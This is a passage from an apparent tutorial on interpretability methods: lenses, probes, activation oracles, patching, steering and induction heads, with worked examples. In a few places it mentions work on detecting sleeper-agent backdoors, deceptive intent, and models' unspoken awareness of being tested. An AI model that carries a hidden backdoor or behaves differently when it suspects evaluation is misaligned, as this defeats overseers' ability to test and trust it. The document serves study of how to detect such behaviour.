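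The twenty passages that most activate a neuron, out of a million tokens, show only its most extreme behaviour, and it may respond to something else at moderate values. A more careful researcher samples passages from the whole range of activations and looks for counterexamples, such as brackets that don't activate a supposed bracket neuron. The choice of text can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something more complicated, partly because any one collection of text covers only a small part of the language. Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires does not show how its output affects later layers.

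### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reuses the model's own output step. The model normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding after the last layer. The logit lens applies them to the residual stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer, which is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first by the final layer. A learner who saw this would know to look for the responsible component around layer 6.

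The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. This is plausible in late layers, because each layer only adds to the stream and most of the final content is already there. Early layers need not use the same directions, and the method's lists for those layers are often gibberish.

The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a small translation for each layer, $W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the output better than the logit lens, but this is a doubtful advantage. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compared such lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the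 activation. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer rather than the intermediate steps of a computation.

### Direct logit attribution, with a worked example

Direct logit attribution decodes a single component's output to the stream, whereas the logit lens decodes the whole stream. It splits the logit difference into a sum of contributions from individual components. Each component's contribution is the dot product of its output with $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, divided by the final normalisation's divisor $s$.

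To see the arithmetic, take an invented model whose stream has three dimensions instead of 768, and ignore $s$, which rescales every share equally. Let $u_{\text{Paris}} = (2, 1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{Rome}} = (0, 1, 2)$, so the difference between them is $(2, 0, -2)$. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Component | Output | Effect on " Paris" | Effect on " Rome" | Share of the difference |
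|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0.5) | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Head A | (2, 0, −0.5) | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| MLP | (0, 4, 0) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Sum | (1.5, 5, 0.5) | 8 | 6 | +2 |

For Head A, the calculation is $2 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 + (-2) \times (-0.5) = 5$. Head A is the only component that favours " Paris", while Head B favours " Rome". The MLP wrote the longest vector but has a share of zero, because it raises both cities' scores equally. It might make the model expect a city rather than some other word. If the wrong answer were " the" instead of " Rome", the MLP could easily have the largest share, so a ranking of components holds only for the pair of tokens the researcher chose.

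The method counts only direct effects, so a component gets no credit for supplying Head A with its information. The method can also give large scores to two components that cancel each other out, one writing a vector and the other removing it. Researchers mostly use the scores to decide which components to test by intervention.

### Linear probes and difference-of-means directions

The lens methods are limited to tokens. If the question is whether the activations represent the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement, researchers usually train a linear probe. They collect labelled texts, run the model, and save the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and position. Then they fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

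$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

predicts the label, where $g$ turns the score into a probability. They measure accuracy on texts that played no part in the fitting. Repeating this for every layer shows where the property becomes readable.

A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the activations of the texts that have the property, averages those of the texts that lack it, and subtracts:

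$$u = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{property}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no property})$$

The score for a new text is $u \cdot h$. The sleeper-agent probe was of this kind, with one text in each set. Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts. If the true statements happen to be shorter than the false ones, the direction will partly measure length. Using matched pairs that differ in one word reduces this problem.

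Linear probes work as well as they do only if models tend to represent concepts as directions in activation space, which is the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$, the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$, and adding $\phi$ to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works like this, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The weak version covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and list several counterexamples to the strong one.

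### The Othello experiment

For a while, the best-known counterexample was Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The model received only the names of the squares played, with no information about the board or the rules. After it had been trained on millions of randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

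A model could do this with a huge collection of surface patterns in the move lists, or it could compute the state of the board and derive the legal moves from it. To look for evidence that the model represents the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 26% on a copy of the model with random weights. Linear probes on the trained model did only a little better than the random-weight baseline, with an error rate of around 20%.

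So the model seemed to represent the board, but not linearly. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg changed the labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. Probes on the later layers classified about 99% of squares correctly.

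Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the discs are labelled. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. Then $m = ct$ is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". If the model represents $m$ along a direction, recovering the colour means computing $c = mt$, a product of two quantities. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so it fails, while a small neural network can learn the product. The relative coding also suits the task because the rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents the board from the point of view of the player to move can use one procedure for every turn.

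The result is strong evidence that this model represents the board, and both teams supported it by editing the represented board and checking that the predicted moves changed to match. It also shows that a failed probe proves little. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled discs by colour, and someone who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the representation wasn't linear. Othello had only a few sensible ways to label a disc, but nobody knows in advance the right labels for something like a model's intention to deceive.

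### Why a successful probe is not enough

A successful probe can mislead too. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. The information may be real but left over from an earlier computation, and no later component uses it. Or the probe may be computing the property itself. If Othello-GPT's activations only stored the list of moves, they would still contain the board in a trivial sense, because a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board from the moves.

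Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to address this last possibility. The researcher gives the same inputs random labels, which have no genuine relationship to the activations, and trains the same kind of probe on them. Any success on this task reflects the probe's own capacity to memorise. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

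In an invented example, a linear probe for parts of speech scores 97% on the real labels and 70% on the random ones, while a neural-network probe scores 98% and 93%. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 27 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. This is one reason to start with the simplest probe that works. Li and colleagues used a different baseline. They trained a probe on an untrained model, which shows how much of the property a probe can recover from the input without any processing the model has learned.

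Neither baseline shows whether the model uses the information. Amnesic probing, a method from 2021, tests this by removing the probe's direction $w$ from the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The vector $\tilde{h}$ has no component along $w$. If the model's performance drops when it continues from $\tilde{h}$, the removed information probably mattered. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still have a second copy of the information along another direction. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, instead tests whether inserting the information is enough to change the output.

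For some purposes, information only needs to be present in the model. For example, a monitor that flags dangerous prompts can rely on a signal the model doesn't use, as long as the signal keeps appearing for the prompts the monitor needs to catch.

### The Jacobian lens

With a probe, users must also decide in advance what to look for. Several newer methods instead turn an activation into words, so they can reveal things users didn't think to look for.

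The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues is the closest to the logit lens. It replaces the assumption that directions keep their meaning with a measurement of what they lead to. If a researcher changes the stream at layer $\ell$ slightly, the final stream changes too, at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. On a single prompt, it would mix the general effect of a direction with whatever the model happens to be doing there, so the method averages over many prompts and positions:

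$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{over prompts and positions } t' \ge t$$

Reading an activation then means computing $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$, which takes one more multiplication than the logit lens. The two methods are the same when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The highest-scoring words are those that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

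The results can be unrelated to the next token. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top entry across a range of layers was "orange". In the last few layers, the list switched to the rest of "crookedly".

To check the method, the team wrote six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. In one of them, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two.

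In an intervention experiment, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they swapped the direction for the model's choice (e.g. soccer) with the direction for another item (e.g. rugby). The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. This suggests that the lens finds directions the model uses when it reports a choice.

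Because the method has one direction per token, "blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black". Roughly the first third of the layers gives noise, and some lists from later layers make no sense. The paper's title refers to a larger claim that these directions work like the "global workspace" some neuroscientists propose for the brain. The lens can be useful even if that comparison fails.

The main attraction for a learner is that $J_\ell$ takes little compute. In GPT-2 small, it is a 768-by-768 matrix for each layer, which software can compute from the model's gradients without training anything. On Sonnet 4.5, averaging over as few as 10 prompts was enough to beat the other two lenses. The website Neuronpedia hosts readings from open models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial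 models and leave open whether small ones have the same structure. They also found the logit lens very useful in practice, so it remains a sensible place to start.

### Models that describe activations

A ranked list of tokens can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Researchers can get sentences instead by using a language model as the decoder. The simplest version, Patchscopes, needs no training. The researcher takes an activation from one run and uses it to replace the activation at the question mark in a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". Each example in the prompt repeats a word or number, so the model should continue the pattern with a word for whatever the pasted activation contains. This works on any open model, but the model was never trained on pasted activations, and its answers can degrade or leave out important content.

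Activation oracles are models trained for this job. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about activations from the original. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the second layer, the software adds the activation $v$ to the stream $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

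$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, others were yes-or-no classification questions, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the text that the activations came from.

Someone who knows the original text can often answer such questions without any activations, so the team also tested the oracles on secrets that the text did not contain. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, so most of its answers were wrong, but the best earlier interpretability method named it only 4% of the time. On three of four tasks of this kind, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative, even when the alternatives included methods that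 used only the model's outputs.

The evidence is weaker when the answer can be inferred from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure severe and common in existing systems. An oracle may therefore correctly identify an angry user without revealing anything about how the model represents anger.

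Natural language autoencoders, the paired model copies that Anthropic used to look for unspoken suspicion of tests, need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how closely the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ matches the original activation $h$ by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

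Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Training the copies on text summaries gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could in principle score well by developing a private code, in which the description doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. They also tested whether the descriptions were causally relevant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations.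 The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time.

False statements about the input remained common throughout training, and the quality of the writing declined. The method is therefore better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered, so the team looked for faulty training examples. They found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

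Both methods are available for open models, though not for the smallest. Karvonen and colleagues published their code and their trained oracles. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, took 10 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Anthropic has released autoencoders for several open models. According to a reader's comment in a discussion of *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the models are Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Even the smallest of these has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and the model that writes the descriptions is a full copy of the model being studied. On a laptop, therefore, the realistic options are the lenses, probes and Patchscopes.

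## How can one show that a component causes a behaviour?

Suppose a researcher can use a probe to decode the country from GPT-2 small's activations at the token " is", and direct logit attribution attributes much of the logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" to one attention head. Both results are observations, so the researcher still has to change the head's output and check whether the logit difference changes.

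A researcher can test whether a component causes a behaviour by running the same model on the same prompt twice and changing a single activation in the second run. The weights and the input are identical, so any difference in the output comes from that change. This is tighter control than in a drug trial, which needs many patients because no two are alike. The hard part is choosing the replacement value, because the experiment only compares the original value with that replacement.

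### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. In zero ablation, the researcher overwrites the component's output with zeros. If the logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" then falls from 3.0 to 0.5 (invented figures), the component mattered on this prompt.

Zero ablation may set a component's output to a value it never normally produces. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, and the variation carries information about the country. Training has fitted every later layer to a residual stream that contains roughly 5 from this head. Zero ablation removes the information, but it also removes the constant 5, which puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components may then fail for reasons unrelated to countries, making the head look more important than it is.

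Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many prompts, which removes only the variation between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this slightly more principled than zero ablation, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. But an average can be unnatural too. The addition networks represented numbers as points on a circle, and the average of those points is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any number.

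Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on a different prompt, which is at least a value the component really produces. The rest of the residual stream still comes from the original prompt, so the model may never have processed that combination before.

Ablation is also unspecific. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that the sentence states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Replacing a component's output with zero or its average can disrupt the answer if the component matters for any of these. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations.

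### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, using two prompts that differ in one chosen detail.

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The capital of France is", and a corrupted prompt, "The capital of Italy is". Both have five tokens, so each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save its activations and record the logit difference, " Paris" minus " Rome".
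3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same logit difference.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the one from the clean run, then let the run continue.
5. Record the new logit difference, and repeat step 4 for every other component of interest.

The patching score measures how much of the clean behaviour the copied activation restored:

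$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here LD is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour completely. In the following invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the corrupted one, so the denominator is 5.0:

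| Activation copied from the clean run | Patched logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Output of head A at " is" | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Output of head B at " is" | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| Output of an early MLP at the country's name | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Final residual stream at " is" | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Head A's score is $(1.0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.6$. Head B's score is negative because its clean output makes " Paris" less likely. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because the early MLP's effect may reach the output through head A and so count towards both scores.

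The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. A component that makes the model predict a city name has the same output for France and Italy, so copying that output from one prompt to the other changes nothing. A low score therefore means only that the component does not carry the difference between the two prompts. To find components that represent the relation instead of the country, a researcher could pair "The capital of France is" with "The language of France is".

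Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large activations, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to smaller ones. In the France example, the researcher can predict two of the scores in advance. Copying the stream at the country's name before the first layer must give a score of 1, since the prompts differ only there. Copying the stream at " is" after the last layer must also give 1, since the prediction is computed from that vector alone. The researcher needs the experiment to find the layers in which high scores move from the country's position to " is". Attention heads in those layers must be carrying the information between the two positions.

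Even locating a component precisely doesn't show what it computes. Nanda stresses in *Attribution Patching* that patching tracks where information goes, not what the model does with it. A head with a high patching score might carry "France" to the last position, where a later MLP converts it to "Paris", or the head might already carry "Paris".

### Why the direction of the patch matters

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. It is the same operation as resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt.

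The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer. In an AND arrangement, C works only if both inputs are clean. In an OR arrangement, one clean input is enough.

| Arrangement | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
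| C needs A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

A researcher who uses only denoising will miss A and B in the AND arrangement, and one who uses only noising will miss them in the OR arrangement. Both will find C. OR arrangements occur in real models such as GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that take over part of a task when an intervention disables the heads that normally do it.

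Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace". Noising either one destroys the answer. Denoising the neuron is enough because its clean activation already contains the results of earlier computation, including the head's. A high denoising score for a late component is therefore not evidence that earlier components are irrelevant.

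Once researchers think their list of components is complete, they can noise everything outside it at once. If the behaviour persists across a wide range of prompts, the list probably contains the components needed for the behaviour, though it may also include unnecessary ones.

### How the corruption and the measure change the result

In 2023, researchers disagreed about how to corrupt a prompt. Some replaced the key word with a similar one, as in the France example. Others kept the prompt and added Gaussian noise to the key word's embedding. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the choice matters.

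Zhang and Nanda first used GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier work with random noise had concluded that the MLPs in the early and middle layers were especially important for recalling facts. When Zhang and Nanda used noise, they also found that the MLPs' measured effect peaked around layer 16. When they replaced the landmark with another landmark instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

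Their second test used a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with " Mary". Certain heads do this by attending to the right name and copying it. On clean prompts, they gave that name 58% of their attention on average. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between "Mary" (26%) and "John" (21%). The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information the second "John" carried.

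This also affected attempts to repair the damage. Restoring the heads that control where the copying heads attend gave a score of 1.04 with word replacement, but only 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda say their evidence that noise puts the model in an unnatural state is tentative, and they don't claim that all results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peaks. They still recommend replacing words whenever a suitable substitute exists.

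The result also depends on which words the researcher changes. Patching missed most of the three main copying heads when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names in the opening clause.

The measure of success can also hide components. Some heads work against the right answer, so restoring them should lower its probability. But with word replacement, the probability of " Mary" in the corrupted run was already down to 0.03 on average, and no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, so a negative effect had to be about −0.027 or lower. They missed one head known to work against the answer because its effect was only −0.022. They did detect it when they used the logit difference, which has no such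 floor.

Probability is also misleading because the same contribution from a component can look decisive or negligible, depending on what the other components have contributed. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 27% to about 73%, but from 0.1% to only about 0.7%. This is one of Heimersheim and Nanda's reasons for preferring the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend it because it can detect components that work against the answer and isn't affected by components that raise both names' logits equally.

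The logit difference can also mislead. In the invented France example, a patch that broke the model and made all logits equal would give a logit difference of 0 and a fairly good score of 0.4. A researcher can catch this by checking whether the logit of " Paris" went up. A fixed preference for one answer can also distort the result. Nanda found that GPT-2 small favours " John" over " Mary" by about 1 logit whatever the sentence means, in a setting where the whole logit difference was about 3. Averaging over pairs with the names swapped cancels out this preference.

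### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component. A head with a high patching score may therefore affect the model's output directly or through another head, and ordinary patching can't distinguish the two. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another and leaves the other routes unchanged.

The original procedure, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), tests the connection between a sending head and a receiving head. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, but gives the sending head its output from the corrupted prompt. All other heads are held at their clean values, so none of them can pass the change along to the receiving head, while the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute as usual. The researcher saves the receiving head's resulting input, then starts a new clean run and inserts only that input. If the logit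 difference falls, the connection between the two heads matters.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is a sum in which the input $x$ appears four times, once for each path:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

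If all four copies are the clean prompt, this is the ordinary network. To test the path through both layers, the researcher puts the corrupted prompt in $x_3$ and leaves the clean prompt in the other three. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ would also change $x_1$.

This lets researchers measure how much an explanation leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simplest account of the induction heads in a small two-layer model by corrupting every path that the account treats as unimportant and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed at each token. On their scale, 0% means that the account does no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means that the error never changes. The simple account scored 28.2%, and adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6%. The account described a real part of the mechanism,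 but even the improved version left out more than half of the effect.

### Attribution patching

Each patch takes a separate run of the model. For a five-token prompt in GPT-2 small, patching every head at every position takes 720 runs, and patching every MLP neuron takes 184,320. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from three passes through the model.

It treats the logit difference as a straight-line function of each activation. The gradient $\partial\,\text{LD}/\partial a$ measures how fast the logit difference changes as activation $a$ changes. Multiplying it by the distance between the corrupted and clean values gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

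$$\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Dividing by $\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$ turns this into an estimate of the patching score. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimated that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is about 30,000 times faster this way than with real patching. The method also works for connections between components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to find and remove a model's least important connections. On average, this recovered known circuits better than earlier automatic methods did.

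A straight line approximates small changes well. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the real effects for the outputs of individual heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways the method misses important components. The first occurs when attention is close to its maximum. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens and gives one of them 99.75%. The softmax is almost flat there, so the gradient is tiny. If a patch lowers that token's raw score by 8, the straight-line estimate is that its attention falls by 2 percentage points, but it actually falls by 88.

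The other problem is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate is $5 - 5 = 0$, and the component drops off the list. Kramár and colleagues reduce the first problem by recomputing the softmax exactly, and the second by repeating the backward pass, blocking one layer's contribution each time. They still treat the results as a shortlist and confirm the top candidates with real patches.

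Attribution patching's errors can be large even for the most important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared its estimates with the real effects in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from about 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest effects. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while real patching ranked it 7th.

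Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the rest of the network responding nonlinearly to the change in activation. They corrected for it by adding a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In one case this cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. In another, where the change was too large, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and they had to split the change into several steps to bring the error down to 18%. By their count, correcting one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching it takes only one forward pass, so someone working with GPT-2 small can simply patch all 144 heads.

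### Steering vectors

Patching inserts an activation that the model computed on another prompt. Steering adds a direction instead, and it can be applied to any prompt. To steer sentiment, for example, a researcher records the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for positive and negative film reviews and computes the difference of means, $s^{\ell}$, just as for a probe. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) builds its vectors from matched pairs, in which the same question is followed by one of two opposite answers. While the model writes, the researcher adds the vector to the stream:

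$$h' = h + \alpha\, s^{\ell}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. If the averages in an invented two-dimensional model are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the steering vector is $(2, 0)$, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it moves an activation from $(0, 4)$ to $(3, 4)$. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers compute a candidate vector for each layer and token position and then choose one.

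If the reviews turn positive, the direction has a causal effect on sentiment. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to represent sentiment, because a large $\alpha$ can push activations far outside their usual range, and interventions on a single direction can work through a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. A useful control is to add random vectors of the same length. Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Opus 4.8 showed why this matters, since irrelevant directions mostly had the same kind of effect, only smaller.

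Steering is easy to try, but its effects are uneven. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that vectors often work in new settings, but for several concepts they fail after reasonable changes to the prompt. Spurious biases also contributed to the effect for some concepts. For instance, if most positive answers in the training pairs were option A, the vector would partly steer towards the letter A.

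Averages can hide this unevenness. If a vector raises the positive score by 1 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the average effect is still a gain of 0.4. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) investigated why some behaviours are harder to steer than others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Steering was more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Researchers can check both conditions before they steer the model.

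Braun's explanation is that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. The evidence for this is correlational, but another of his results fits it. Seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. A vector that steers well is therefore not necessarily the direction the model itself uses for the behaviour.

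## What does a worked-out circuit look like?

Patching can show that a component matters to a behaviour, but to describe a circuit, researchers also have to work out what each component passes to the next and how the last one produces the answer. Attention heads are a good place to begin. Elhage and colleagues isolated them by studying toy transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

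In a one-layer model of this kind, every head reads the token embeddings directly. Leaving aside positions and normalisation, two large tables describe everything a head can do. Each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key circuit determines where the head looks:

$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$$

Here $W_E$ turns a token into its embedding, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the query and the key. Each entry gives the raw attention score between a current token and an earlier one. The output-value circuit determines what the head copies:

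$$W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

Each entry shows how much full attention to one token would raise or lower the logit of another. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look for the largest ones.

The tables can explain odd mistakes. Suppose one head helps a model complete "keep … in" with " mind" and "keep … at" with " bay". Its query-key circuit makes both " in" and " at" attend to "keep", and its output-value circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both " mind" and " bay". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

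Most heads in these models copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. The researchers tested for this using the eigenvalues of each head's output-value circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, so a copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues. By this test, which the researchers consider imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads were copying.

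An attention head in a one-layer model copies crudely, because its attention score depends only on the current token and the earlier token it might attend to. It can raise the logit of " sat" because " sat" appeared earlier in the text, but it can't take into account which word came before it.

### How an induction head continues a phrase

A model with two layers can. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two heads in different layers can work together to predict " sat":

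1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at " sat" attends one position back and copies information about " cat" into the stream at " sat".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a key at " sat". This key now contains information about the preceding word, " cat".
3. At the second " cat", the induction head computes a query from the current word. The query matches the key at " sat", so the head attends there.
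4. The head's output-value circuit copies what it finds, which raises the logit of " sat".

The same procedure works for any repeated sequence of tokens. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

The match in step 3 comes from one term in the induction head's raw attention score. For a current position $t$ and an earlier position $t'$, this term is

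$$x_t^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K \left(W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\right) x_{t'-1}$$

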